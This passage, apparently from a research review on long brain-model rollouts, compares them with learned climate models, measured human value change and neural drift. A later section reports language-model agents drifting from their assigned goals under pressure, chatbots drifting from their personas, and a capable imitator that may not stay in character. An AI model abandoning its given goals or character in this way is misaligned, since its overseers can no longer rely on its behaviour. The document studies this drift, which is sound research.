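The answers can also be unreliable because stimulation may itself change the cortex, and with it the expert's later answers, according to Song, Kerr and colleagues (2013) in *Cortical Plasticity Induced by Spike-Triggered Microstimulation in Primate Somatosensory Cortex*. *Microstimulation reveals anesthetic state-dependent effective connectivity of neurons in cerebral cortex* (2024) reports that how neurons influence one another in rats depends on the depth of anesthesia, so an answer obtained in one state may be wrong in another. Dura-Bernal, Li and colleagues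 (2014), in *Modulation of virtual arm trajectories via microstimulation in a spiking model*, avoided both problems by stimulating a simulated cortex that moved a virtual arm. They could reset the simulation after each of 1,536 test sequences, which is impossible in an animal.

A session can also include many pulses without much variety. The monkey recordings in *Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining* (2026) include about 15,000 pairs of light pulses per session, but the two stimulation sites stay the same throughout a session.

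García Alanis and colleagues suggest using timed sights and sounds, mental tasks, drugs and parts of psychotherapy as non-electrical pushes, which could reach slow variables that a pulse to a few neurons would not. In the earlier example, an hour of undisturbed recording cannot reliably distinguish a mood-like variable with a memory of 56 minutes from one that grows without limit. If an experimenter pushes that variable five standard deviations from its usual level at the start of the hour, its return stands out from the noise, and the standard error of the estimated $a$ falls from 0.00014 to about 0.00004. That hour contains as much information about $a$ as roughly 11 undisturbed hours.

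By the same calculation, the recording has to last only about half as long as the variable's memory instead of eight times as long, so a variable with a one-year memory would need about six months of recording instead of eight years. This assumes that the instrument measures the variable directly and that the variable follows the same rule far from its usual level as it does near it. Nobody could ethically push the variable that far in a volunteer on purpose, but a recording that ran for months might include an event that did, such as a bereavement or a new job.

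### Simulated animals that sense and act

An embodied rollout adds a body and a world to the model. Researchers have built simulated animals in several ways, and the table shows which ones learn from recorded activity.

| System | Source of its parameters | Does its output change its input? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly brain | Wiring diagram of about 140,000 neurons | No, researchers supply the taste of sugar | Feeding and grooming |
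| Worm models | Wiring diagram limits the connections | Yes | A few specific behaviors |
| Virtual animals trained by reinforcement learning | Rewards in a simulated world | Yes | Remembering and finding a reward |
| Mouse network of Sourmpis and colleagues | Recorded activity and jaw movement | No, the jaw movement is only an output | Deciding whether to lick |

The fly model comes from a group at the University of California, Berkeley. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports that its firing rates matched those of real flies reasonably well, but that the researchers silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering with feeding. The model did not fly, learn or socialize. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the worm models, and Mineault and colleagues describe the virtual animals.

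No system in the table both learned from recorded brain activity and determines its own input, as an embodied rollout of a brain model would require. One reason is that moving animals are hard to record. Schons reports that even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has roughly 300 neurons, the best recordings capture about half the neurons when the animal is held still and less than a third when it crawls freely. Another reason is that some senses are hard to simulate. Mineault and colleagues note that vision is fairly easy to approximate with a virtual camera, while smell and rodent whisker touch are much harder. They add that there is no mathematically precise theory of the stability of embodied simulations.

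They also suggest adapting a model inside its virtual world, for example with reinforcement learning, for situations the recordings do not cover. This could make the model more robust, but training on a designer's chosen rewards could overwrite priorities that came from the recorded person.

### How feedback from a world corrects errors

Consider a simulated person walking through a doorway:

1. A small error in the predicted brain activity turns the body slightly to the left.
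2. The simulator calculates where the body now is.
3. The doorway appears to the right of center in the model's next visual input.
4. People drift and correct themselves all the time, so a recording of walking would contain many examples of this view followed by a turn to the right.
5. The model turns right, and the error shrinks.

The slow variable with $a=0.9999$ shows the size of the effect. A constant error of $b=0.001$ per step shifted its resting point by 10. If the senses add a correction of strength $k$, the deviation $e_t$ follows

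$$e_{t+1}=(a-k)\,e_t+b,\qquad e_\infty=\frac{b}{1-a+k}$$

and $k=0.01$ reduces the shift to about 0.1. Feedback from the world can therefore replace a strong internal pull, and it works without new measurements of the original brain.

The sign of $k$ depends on what the model has learned and on how the world reacts. If a slightly irritable simulated person answers a friend curtly, and the friend becomes distant, the person becomes more irritable. Here $k$ is negative, and a value of $-0.0002$ is enough to make the deviation grow instead of shrink. Each round also takes the model further from its training data. A volunteer in a scanner watches a film that continues whatever they do, so the recording contains no replies to their own actions. An odd remark by the model could bring a reply unlike anything in the recording, and the next prediction would start from unfamiliar input.

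An embodied rollout shows the consequences of each action the model takes but, unlike DAgger, does not show what the recorded person would have done instead.

### Whether the world holds goals in place

In the doorway example, what the person sees corrects their path but not their choice of door. If the model's goal drifts from the kitchen to the bedroom, the views along the way are consistent with the new goal, so they don't correct the drift, and $k$ is zero for such a goal.

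Some goals do have support from outside the brain, such as the body's needs or, for people, calendars, jobs and families. The mice in the licking experiment wanted water because the experimenters had restricted their drinking. Thirst comes from the body and returns whether or not the brain remembers it, so a simulated body with realistic needs would keep renewing goals of this kind. This is the best reason to expect an embodied rollout to keep its priorities longer than one without a body.

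For most values the support is weaker. Two people can attend the same dinner and leave with different priorities, so what a person sees and hears cannot by itself determine what they care about. The brain recordings provide similar evidence. In Spectator, the film still improved forecasts after the viewer's starting state had almost no remaining effect on them. Sensory input kept the model's activity close to a typical viewer's, but not necessarily to that particular viewer's.

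Feedback can restore a value only if a change in the value alters what the model senses and the model has learned to respond by returning to its old standard. A friend who objects to a lie meets the first condition, but the model might respond by defending the lie, and recordings of people watching films contain almost no evidence about which response the person would choose. In a simulated world, the friend would also have to be a model, with errors of its own. Having the model control a robot among real people would avoid that problem, though those people might gradually adjust to the change instead of objecting.

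In the embodied Turing test, judges decide whether a simulated animal behaves like a real one. Mineault and colleagues describe it as a test of whether behavior is representative of the species, so a simulated person whose values drifted from one ordinary set to another would still pass.

A perturbation test could show whether the world a model acts in keeps its choices from drifting, or only its sensory activity. Researchers could start two copies of the model from the same moment in the same world and offer one of them money to break a promise. They would then compare the copies' sensory activity and later choices with each other, and the choices with those the recorded person made after a similar offer. If the copies' sensory activity became alike again but their choices stayed different, the world would be keeping only the sensory activity from drifting.

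## Learned weather and climate models that run for simulated years

The brain rollouts described so far lasted five minutes at most, but networks trained to predict the next few hours of weather have run for a thousand simulated years. The atmosphere is chaotic, and *A Deep Learning Earth System Model for Efficient Simulation* (Cresswell-Clay, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts the limit for predicting its exact state at roughly two weeks. These runs are therefore the clearest test of whether a network trained on short steps can stay realistic long after accurate forecasting becomes impossible.

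### Five models and their longest runs

Most of these networks learn from ERA5, a record of the world's weather since 1940 that combines observations with a physics-based forecasting model. In *ACE*, Watt-Meyer, Dresdner and colleagues (2023) instead trained a network to imitate a physics-based model of the atmosphere. In *ACE2*, Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) trained one version of its successor on ERA5 and another on output from a physics-based model. During a run, ACE2 receives sea surface temperatures, carbon dioxide levels and incoming sunlight as inputs instead of predicting them.

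Cresswell-Clay and colleagues' model, DLESyM, needs no supplied sea temperatures because a second network simulates the sea surface. NeuralGCM, introduced in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023), uses conventional equations to calculate the air's motion and a network to handle processes too small for the equations to resolve. The small model in *LUCIE* (2024) can be trained on as little as two years of ERA5. The LUCIE errors in the table come from *High-Resolution Climate Projections Using Diffusion-Based Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator* (2026).

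| Model | Time between predictions | Length of run | Predictions in the run | What stayed realistic | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 6 hours | 100 years | 146,000 | The climate of the model it imitates | Surface pressure drifted and the strength of the seasons fluctuated |
| ACE2 | 6 hours | 1,000 years | 1.46 million | Total moisture, seasons and average climate | In a shorter run, a wind cycle high above the equator had the wrong period |
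| DLESyM | 12 hours (air), 4 days (sea) | 1,000 years | 730,000 (air) | Global temperature, seasons and sharply defined storms | El Niño was too weak |
| LUCIE | 6 hours | 100 years, 100 times | 146,000 | Average climate, yearly cycle and extremes | Land was too warm, the northern jet stream too far north, and rainfall too low |
| NeuralGCM (2023) | 1 hour | 30 years | 263,000 | Temperature trends in some of the runs | About a third of the runs became unstable |

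In the brain models, 1.46 million predictions would cover about an hour of Csaky's MEG tokens, 5.6 days of zebrafish activity at the three steps a second used by Fatehmanesh Vegas and colleagues, or 25 days of fMRI at 1.49 seconds a step.

A single thousand-year run is weak evidence of reliability. In *Long-Range Distillation*, Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025) ran a version of DLESyM, retrained with one fewer atmospheric variable, for 90 years from each of 200 starting dates. About 14 percent of the runs became unstable. If failures come at a constant rate, this is about one every 600 simulated years, and the model would still have a 19 percent chance of completing a thousand-year run.

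The original DLESyM probably fails less often than once per 600 years. Besides the thousand-year run, it completed twelve runs of 100 years, and at that failure rate all 13 would succeed only about 2.5 percent of the time. It also showed no instability in the first 100 years when started from the same dates as the retrained version's failed runs. Two trainings of nearly the same network can therefore differ greatly in stability.

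### How early weather networks broke down

Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh (2023), in *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models*, ran several leading weather networks far beyond their usual forecasts of a week or two. FourCastNet, GraphCast and a version of Pangu-Weather with one-hour steps blew up. Versions of Pangu-Weather with longer steps kept producing plausible weather maps, but their average winds over ten years were wrong. They were strong at the equator, where the real average is close to zero.

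Chattopadhyay and colleagues blame spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns and neglect fine ones. They show how this happens in a network with one hidden layer. Let $k$ be the wavenumber, the number of waves that fit across the map, $A(k)$ the size of the network's error at that scale, and $w$ one of its weights. The adjustment that training makes to the weights is roughly proportional to

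$$A(k)\,e^{-|\pi k/2w|}$$

With $w=1$, the exponential is about 0.2 for $k=1$ and 0.00000015 for $k=10$. Fine structure also has little energy. In the simulated simplified atmospheric flow, the largest waves have about a million times the power of the smallest, so $A(k)$ is small at fine scales even if the network gets them completely wrong. The network therefore almost stops improving once it gets the broad pattern right.

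A learned weather model's first prediction can look accurate even when its small eddies are too weak or too strong, because the usual scores depend mainly on large features. Eddies of different sizes exchange energy, so within weeks or months the error reaches the jet stream and other large features. The simulated weather becomes too smooth if the large-scale flow loses energy, and the rollout becomes numerically unstable if the flow gains energy.

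Their remedy has three parts:

1. An extra term in the loss penalizes errors in fine structure.
2. The network estimates the rate of change four times within each step, and a standard numerical method combines the estimates.
3. Every two simulated days, the program retunes the last layers of the network until the energy at fine scales matches the average in the training data.

In the simplified flow, the four-part step slowed the growth of error for about 30 days, but the rollout was unphysical by day 60. The extra loss term corrected the fine structure of a single prediction, but error grew faster than in the plain network. Combining the two also failed by day 60. Only the run that also used the retuning stayed realistic, and it did so for 300,000 simulated days. With all three changes, a network trained on three variables from ERA5 ran for ten simulated years.

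These tests are consistent with fine-scale errors spreading, but they do not support Chattopadhyay and colleagues' claim that spectral bias is the universal cause of blow-ups. Correcting the first step alone made the rollout worse, and they concede that GraphCast's instability may have another cause, because its fine-scale error stayed constant. DLESyM was trained on ordinary squared error and still produced sharp storms for a thousand simulated years. However, *Machine learning for climate physics and simulations* (2024) lists instability among the effects of spectral bias, and *Turb-L1* (2025) attributes failures in long turbulence simulations to it. Spectral bias is probably one important cause among several.

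Brain signals also have most of their power in slow rhythms, so squared-error training may similarly underweight fast activity. How much this would degrade predictions of slower activity depends on how strongly fast and slow activity interact. The retuning step would be hard to apply to brain models because it relies on the atmosphere's fine-scale energy staying nearly constant. A brain's spectrum changes between waking and sleep, and pulling it toward a single average would distort both states.

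### What keeps the later models stable

In ACE2, part of the answer is physical bookkeeping. The total mass of dry air never changes, which makes it a slow variable with $a=1$ and nothing to pull it back after an error. If a network adds a constant bias of one part in a million at every step, the error exceeds the whole mass of the atmosphere within 1.46 million steps. The surface pressure in the first ACE drifted in a similar way. In ACE2, the program adjusts the pressure everywhere by the same amount after each prediction, so that the total mass matches the previous step. It also rescales the rainfall $P$:

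$$P'=\frac{P}{\langle P\rangle}\Big\langle E-\frac{\Delta W}{\Delta t}\Big\rangle$$

Here $E$ is evaporation, $\Delta W$ is the change in the air's moisture over a step of length $\Delta t$, and the angle brackets denote global averages. The moisture the air gains then exactly equals evaporation minus rainfall. The program makes the same corrections during training, so the network learns to work with them.

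The ocean also helps keep the model stable, because the program overwrites the sea surface temperature with supplied values at every step. The ocean changes slowly and covers most of the planet, so this removes much of the opportunity for drift. For the thousand-year run, Watt-Meyer and colleagues repeated one average year of sea surface temperatures and held carbon dioxide at its average for 1990 to 2020. This is similar to a brain model being given the same film as input a thousand times, and it provides little evidence about whether a model can maintain slow variables of its own.

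DLESyM is better evidence on that question. Its loss covers only one day of weather and eight days of ocean, it has no conservation rules, and it generates its own sea temperatures, but its global temperatures hardly drifted over a thousand simulated years. In a 100-year run, it produced weak El Niño and La Niña events, the warm and cold phases of a cycle in the tropical Pacific, about every four years, as in the real ocean. Short-step training can therefore produce a cycle hundreds of times longer than the training horizon. However, the training record covers about 33 years, or roughly eight of these cycles, while an hour of brain recording would not contain even one week-long mood cycle.

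Researchers disagree about how much the link between air and sea matters for stability. *DLESyM-Ocean* (2026) suggests that leaving it out may contribute to instability in networks that simulate only the atmosphere. But ACE2 and LUCIE simulate only the atmosphere and are stable, so a simulated ocean is not essential. Physical equations do not guarantee stability either, since a third of the early NeuralGCM runs failed despite using them.

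Watt-Meyer and colleagues also selected their networks by long-run behavior. After each pass through the training data, they ran eight five-year simulations and kept the version with the most accurate average climate. They then compared four separately trained networks in twelve more five-year runs. In the group trained on a physics-based model's output, one of the four was much worse than the others at reproducing year-to-year changes. Selecting networks this way requires a record at least as long as the test runs, so brain researchers could compare models only on runs of minutes or hours.

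Some of what keeps these models stable also makes them less realistic. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) explain in their review, *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, that many weather networks filter out fine detail, partly because squared error favors smooth forecasts. This helps long runs but suppresses extremes. They add that networks trained on records like ERA5 can have a weak or absent butterfly effect, so small disturbances don't grow as they would in real weather. Martin and colleagues found that even large disturbances grew too slowly in DLESyM, probably because the model has so few variables. DLESyM may thus be stable partly because it is less chaotic than the atmosphere. A brain model with the same fault could have realistic rhythms and moods on average but react too little to events.

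### Stable runs under a changed climate

A model that reproduces today's climate may still respond wrongly when conditions change. Sea temperatures and carbon dioxide rose together in ACE2's training data, so the network could not separate their effects. Watt-Meyer and colleagues ran the version trained on output from a physics-based model with rising sea temperatures but carbon dioxide fixed at its 1940 level. Most of the near-surface warming disappeared, though much of it should have remained because warmer seas heat the air above them and the nearby land.

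*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight learned models on the same tests. Each model simulated 1978 to 2024 using recorded sea temperatures, and most matched ERA5's average climate better than a conventional physics-based model that was not directly tuned to ERA5. The inputs excluded carbon dioxide because its steady rise can let a network identify the date and memorize when particular El Niños occurred.

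Henn and colleagues then repeated the simulation with every sea temperature raised by 2 or 4 degrees. No observations exist for such a world, but physics-based models consistently predict that land would warm more than the sea. NeuralGCM and DLESyM came fairly close to this pattern. Two other models warmed the land, but without the expected extra amount. Three others, including a new version of ACE2, warmed the air over the ocean too little and implausibly cooled the land. Their averages cover the full 46 years, so these models gave the wrong answer without blowing up.

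The same three models had also underestimated the warming from 2015 to 2024, a decade outside most of the models' training data. That milder test gave some warning of the larger failure. DLESyM did well, but its training data included the first year and a half of that decade, and its method of filling in sea temperatures over land also warmed its land inputs. Henn and colleagues doubt that these filling methods alone explain the differences between models.

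Beucler and colleagues think learning the response to new conditions from observations alone appears infeasible. They ask researchers to give a model each outside influence as a separate input that can be varied on its own, and to test the model on conditions outside the record. *LUCIE-3D* (2025) describes a successor to LUCIE built for this purpose. Similarly, if a person's job, friends and mood all changed together during a brain recording, a model could predict every recorded day well and still be wrong about how the person would respond to losing only the job.

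### What carries over to brains

ACE2 trained on about 67 years of ERA5 and ran for 15 times as long, and DLESyM ran for about 30 times the length of its record. A rollout 30 times as long as the training data would last 60 hours for the two-hour zebrafish recording and about 58 days for the 46.6 hours of fMRI that Wei and colleagues had from each person. A simulated year would be 188 times as long as each person's fMRI data. The number of frames may not be the obstacle, since two years of six-hourly weather amount to about 2,900 frames, fewer than the 7,879 in the zebrafish recording. But those two years include two full seasonal cycles and hundreds of storms, while the zebrafish recording is too short to cover one night.

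Martin and colleagues point out that even 40 years of weather contain few independent examples of seasonal variation, and networks trained to jump weeks ahead in one step memorize them. ERA5 is also more complete than any brain recording because a physics-based model fills the gaps between observations. Building a similar record for a brain would first require an accurate brain model. However, DLESyM needs only nine atmospheric variables and one for the sea, while leading forecasting networks use about 100. Cresswell-Clay and colleagues expect that modeling the ocean more completely will correct DLESyM's weak El Niño. A brain model fitted to a partial recording might likewise run stably but get the strength of slow changes wrong.

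Nobody knows of a quantity that thinking conserves. Blood supply and maximum firing rates can limit neural activity, but they don't constrain whether someone values honesty over money. A designer could still hold a personal value constant by measuring it in the model's state and resetting it at every step, as ACE2 does with the mass of dry air. This would require a reliable way to read values from simulated activity. It would also block changes in values that the real person would have gone through. ACE2 avoids this problem because the mass of dry air really is constant.

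The conditions supplied to a climate model are easier to imitate, though only in part. A simulated person could receive the cycle of day and night, hunger, and a calendar from outside, but people choose much of the rest of their input, including their friends and what they read. The closest climate equivalent is DLESyM, which couples an air network and a sea network so that each one's output becomes the other's input. Cresswell-Clay and colleagues trained the two networks separately on recorded data and joined them only for the rollout, which is encouraging for embodied models. However, the climate record contains decades of the real sea responding to the real air, whereas scanner recordings contain almost nothing of the surroundings responding to the volunteer's actions.

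The laws that move the air are also the same in the training data and in the rollout. A brain learns, so the rules that produce its next state change with experience. In a model with fixed parameters, anything the simulated person learns can be stored only in the simulated activity, and Spectator's slowest pattern fades in about five minutes. The learned models disagreed even in the tests with warmer seas, which changed the conditions but not the laws.

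The best argument for long brain rollouts is that DLESyM stayed realistic for a thousand simulated years with few variables, short training horizons and no physical rules, which shows that compounding error can be avoided in a chaotic natural system. The strongest reply is that the models reproduced average weather well but had trouble with slow cycles and with responses to new conditions. A person's values also change slowly, and they matter most in unfamiliar situations. These results make it plausible that a brain model could produce realistic ordinary activity for perhaps tens of times the length of a good recording, but they give much less reason to expect its priorities to stay realistic for that long.

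## Drift of values in people and in models trained on human behavior

Any test of whether a brain model's values are stable needs an estimate of how much people's own values change. Psychologists measure this by giving the same people the same questionnaire years apart. Most use Shalom Schwartz's division of values into ten types, including benevolence, security, achievement and power. The usual measure is the rank-order correlation between early and later answers, which is 1 if everyone keeps their place relative to everyone else and 0 if the early answers don't help predict the later ones.

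### How much people's values change

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, questioned 1,599 Dutch people seven times between 2008 and 2020 about nine of the ten value types. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, had Australians pick the most and least important values from short lists, then do so again two years later. They also measured personality traits, which describe how someone tends to behave rather than what they want. Damian, Spengler and colleagues (2019), in *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six*, compared Americans' answers about their traits in adolescence with their answers 50 years later. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* covers six years.

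| Study | People | What it measured | Time between answers | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake and colleagues | 2,875 | Values | 2 years | 0.55 |
| Lake and colleagues | 2,424 | Traits | 2 years | 0.75 |
| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 | Values | 1 to 3 years | 0.53 |
| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 | Values | 12 years | 0.44 |
| Medical students | 244 | Traits | 6 years | 0.56 |
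| Damian and colleagues | 1,795 | Traits | 50 years | 0.23 (0.31 after correction for measurement error) |

The figures for values look low, but most of the shortfall is probably not drift. In the Dutch data, answers one year apart correlate at 0.54 on average. If steady drift caused that, 12 years would leave $0.54^{12}$, or about 0.0006, and the actual figure is 0.44. Most of the gap must open within the first year and then almost stop growing, as it would if it came from imprecise questions, careless answers or the mood of the day. A simple formula separates this from lasting change:

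$$\rho(t)=r_0\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

Here $r_0$ is the correlation that two questionnaires would have if the underlying values had not changed, and $\tau$ is the time constant of the change in those values. The one-year and 12-year figures give $r_0\approx0.55$ and $\tau\approx54$ years. The formula then predicts a correlation of 0.52 for answers three years apart, and the measured figure is 0.525. On this reading, people's underlying values correlate at about 0.98 with their values a year earlier and at about 0.80 with those 12 years earlier. These numbers are rough, because so few intervals can hardly test the formula, but they are a usable benchmark for "as stable as a person".

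A person's values change so slowly that no recording could be long enough for a model to learn the rate. This may not matter for a run of a year or two, because a model that held the values constant would be nearly right. The main requirement for a short run is therefore that the model introduce no drift of its own.

A correlation across people can't be computed for a single person, and a brain model copies one person. Leijen and colleagues also ranked each person's nine values in 2008 and again in 2020, then correlated the two rankings. The average correlation was 0.61 and the median 0.70. A quarter of the participants scored below 0.47, and one person's order had almost exactly reversed. Some of this is noise, since a ranking of nine items is easy to disturb. Still, a large change in a model's values over 12 simulated years would not prove that the model was faulty.

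Lake and colleagues found that the values people rank highest are usually the steadiest. For the wish for power over resources, the correlation over two years was 0.92 near the top of the importance range and 0.25 near the bottom. Among highly ranked values the average was 0.77, about the same as for personality traits. Caring, dependability and security were exceptions. Only 39 percent of the original participants completed the last survey, and they were older, so the sample may be steadier than the population. A model whose top priority slipped to the middle of the list would be more worrying than one whose middling values changed places.

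How much a person's values normally change, which is the baseline for judging a model's drift, also depends on age. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used two German panels that covered 18 and 26 years and found that all values change up to about age 40. Concern for others and for order and tradition rose, while interest in status and success fell. Leijen and colleagues likewise found the most change in their youngest generation. For personality traits, the meta-analysis *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), with 178,503 people, found that rank-order stability levels off around age 25. These results are compatible because people can all shift in the same direction and keep their places relative to one another. If a model of a 25-year-old held every value fixed for 15 years, it would no longer match the person.

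The changes add up over a lifetime. Damian and colleagues found that between 20 and 60 percent of people had reliably changed on each trait after 50 years. They also discuss a 63-year study of 174 people that found almost no stability. They suspect this was due to the short questionnaire and the change of raters, from teachers when the participants were 14 to the participants themselves and people close to them at 77.

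People's intuitions are a poor substitute for these measurements. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various things change over a lifetime, and they ranked personality near the bottom. Data on 166,971 people in four countries showed that average trait levels change as much as life satisfaction or income, and often more. A friend who found a ten-year-old copy "not like her" might be reacting to an ordinary amount of change.

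### Neurons that change while behavior holds

Many cortical neurons change what they respond to over days and weeks, even while the animal performs the same task equally well. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. For *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) imaged more than 110,000 neurons in six mice that walked through a figure-8 maze in up to 14 sessions over 47 days. The correlation between activity patterns at the same place in the maze was 0.47 for neighboring sessions and 0.12 for the most distant ones. It decayed by a factor of $e$ about every 33 days, with no clear sign that it would level off above zero.

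Peters and colleagues found that the changes were consistent with a rotation of the whole pattern. If $x$ and $y$ are the activity patterns at two places and $R$ is a rotation, then

$$\lVert Rx-Ry\rVert=\lVert x-y\rVert$$

so places that were easy to tell apart remain easy to tell apart. The neurons that read the pattern still have to adapt. Suppose a downstream neuron computes the weighted sum $w\cdot x$. After the rotation it receives $Rx$, and its output stays the same if its weights rotate too, since $(Rw)\cdot(Rx)=w\cdot x$. With the old weights, the output would generally be wrong.

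It is uncertain how much of the drift comes from inside the brain. Removing the effect of the mice's position, speed, acceleration and force on the apparatus slowed the decay only slightly. But Peters and colleagues moved the reward to the other side of the maze after the tenth session, so the last sessions also include a change in the task, and their controls didn't include gaze. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, tracked the eyes of 14 people who looked at the same pictures in six sessions over two to four weeks. Where they looked gradually changed. When Yuan and colleagues masked the pictures to match these changes and fed them to a fixed artificial vision network, its activity also drifted. They didn't record brain activity, so the study shows that changes in gaze can produce drift, but not how much of the drift in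 the brain they explain.

Other explanations place the cause in the neurons. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* reviews several, including noisy learning that moves among equally good solutions and the storage of new memories over old ones. *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization* attributes drift to continued learning after the task is mastered. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* shows that changes in how easily neurons fire could be enough to cause drift. The amount of drift also varies by brain area. According to *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex*, visual neurons' preferences for simple line orientations hold for weeks, whereas the code for odors drifts unless the animal smells them often.

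Behavior can survive drift in neural activity in two ways. The drift may occur in directions that downstream neurons ignore, as *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* describes, or the downstream neurons may keep relearning. In the model network of *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, performance stayed good while learning continued, but dropped sharply when the researchers froze the output weights and let the hidden layers drift without a learning signal.

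A model with fixed parameters avoids this kind of drift, but it also can't relearn to compensate if its activity wanders for another reason. Re-anchoring a model with single-neuron data becomes harder with time. At the rate in the mouse study, a recording made a year later would share almost nothing with the code the model had learned. Because the rotation $R$ preserves distances, researchers could in principle recover it by repeating a familiar film and matching the old responses to the new ones. Averaged signals such as fMRI may drift less, since changes in neighboring neurons can partly cancel. The match between simulated and recorded neurons is a bad measure of whether values have stayed the same, because it can fall to almost nothing in a living animal whose behavior is unchanged.

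### What isolation does to people

A rollout that gets no input from a body or a film resembles a person deprived of sensory input, and people do badly in that condition. In 1954 Bexton, Heron and Scott of McGill University reported paying students to lie on a bed in a lit cubicle, wearing translucent goggles and cuffs that dulled touch. Few stayed longer than two or three days. They became irritable, did worse on simple mental tests, and many hallucinated patterns or whole scenes. Heron later reported that isolated students who heard a recorded talk arguing for the existence of ghosts and similar phenomena changed their beliefs much more than a comparison group that heard the same talk.

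Expectation explains part of the effects of isolation. In 1964 Orne and Scheibe put volunteers in an ordinary room, but gave them a release form and a "panic button" as if the experiment were dangerous. They reported many of the same symptoms as isolated people. Sensory loss without that suggestion has milder effects. Some people who lose much of their sight see vivid images, a condition called Charles Bonnet syndrome, but they usually know that the images aren't real.

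An accurate brain model should become disturbed in isolation, because the person would. Its values could change within days without any compounding error, so even a perfect copy needs realistic input to keep its values stable. Running a copy much faster than a person also isolates it. At 10,000 times human speed, a friend who takes one minute to reply would be silent for about a week of the copy's time.

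### Language models that run on their own output

No brain rollout has run long enough for anyone to measure its values, but rollouts of models trained on what people write and choose have. Of these models, Centaur is the closest to a simulated volunteer. Binz and colleagues (2025) made it by fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter language model on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur is trained with teacher forcing, so it predicts each choice from the person's real earlier choices.

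Binz and colleagues then ran Centaur on its own choices. In a task with two slot machines, it earned about as much as people did and, like them, directed its exploration toward the machine it had less information about. In a two-stage learning task, its strategies ranged from habit to planning, much as the volunteers' did. So a model of behavior can stay humanlike in rollout for the length of a laboratory session, but that is too short to reveal slow drift. Centaur also imitates a population, so, as with the MEG rollouts, a run could drift from one person's style to another's without leaving the human range.

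Arike and colleagues (2025) studied longer runs, using language models as agents. They gave each agent a goal in its instructions and had it trade in a simulated stock market that put pressure on it to pursue other goals. All the models drifted to some degree. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting prompts, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to copy patterns in the agent's own record, as would happen if errors compounded.

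Menon and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in the same simulation. These mostly kept their goals when they started afresh, but many drifted when they had to continue a run in which a weaker agent had already strayed. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this drift. A model can therefore look stable because it rarely makes the first mistake, yet be unable to recover from one.

Chatbots also drift from the personas they are assigned. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots characters to play, had them talk to each other, and found significant drift within eight exchanges. They traced it to how the models distribute attention over their input. The instructions stay in the context window but make up a smaller share of it as the conversation grows. If attention were spread evenly, a 200-token instruction would receive 10 percent of it in a 2,000-token context and 0.2 percent in a 100,000-token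 context. Strengthening the model's attention to the instructions reduced the drift.

Christina Lu and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of three models that separates the usual helpful assistant from other characters. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, moved the activity away from the assistant's end. Keeping the activity within its normal range along this direction roughly halved harmful answers to prompts that tried to change the model's character, with little loss of ability.

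All these remedies use a fixed reference, either a written goal or a measured direction. A brain model has no written goal in its input, and the recording that started its rollout soon leaves the context window. Lu and colleagues' method could carry over if researchers found a direction in simulated brain activity that tracked a value. But Lu and colleagues found their direction by having language models play hundreds of characters, which a volunteer in a scanner cannot do.

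In other respects, evidence from language models applies only loosely to models trained on brain recordings. Language models copy outward behavior, mostly text, in which people often state their values. Developers also train most agents and chatbots by reinforcement, rewarding answers that raters or automatic checks prefer, so the persona that drifts comes partly from that training. None of these models was fitted to one brain. They do show that a network can keep an assigned goal through a long run, and that its own past output, among other things, can pull it away from that goal.

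### Wyeth's argument that a copy would drift

Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, expects even an emulation that starts as a perfect copy of a person, if made only once, to drift from the original's state of mind unless someone takes deliberate countermeasures. He thinks a typical copy would care at least a little about its original, and that for some people the two could be almost perfectly aligned. But the copy would have to keep studying the original just to know what she now wants, and he suspects that near-perfect alignment would usually decay into weaker alignment or something worse.

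The copy's values would diverge from the original's because the two have different experiences, and no improvement in one-step accuracy would prevent this. By the Dutch figures, the original's values change only slightly in a year. The copy's circumstances would be far stranger than a Dutch adult's, so most of the divergence might come from changes in the copy.

Wyeth would build the copy by imitation learning, and he starts from a difficulty raised by Eliezer Yudkowsky. To predict a person's next action, a model has to assign a probability to every action the person might take, which is harder than producing one plausible action. Training might therefore favor a network more capable than the person, which would play the person as an actress plays a part, with no guarantee of staying in character in a new situation. Wyeth accepts this argument except when the model's input fully determines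 the person's next action, because predicting the action is then no harder than simulating it.

So he proposes giving the model neural and other bodily data, which make the next action much easier to predict. With fresh data the model could simply detect a decision that the brain had already made. To prevent this, the data become increasingly outdated as training proceeds. If $a_t$ is the person's action, $b$ the neural data, $s$ the situation and $d$ the delay, the model learns

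$$p_\theta(a_t\mid b_1,\dots,b_{t-d};\;s_1,\dots,s_t)$$

with $d$ rising from zero. At $d=0$ the model is a decoder. At a delay of one hour it has to carry the person's state forward for an hour by itself. The schedule gradually turns one-step prediction into a long rollout with the brain's real state as its starting point.

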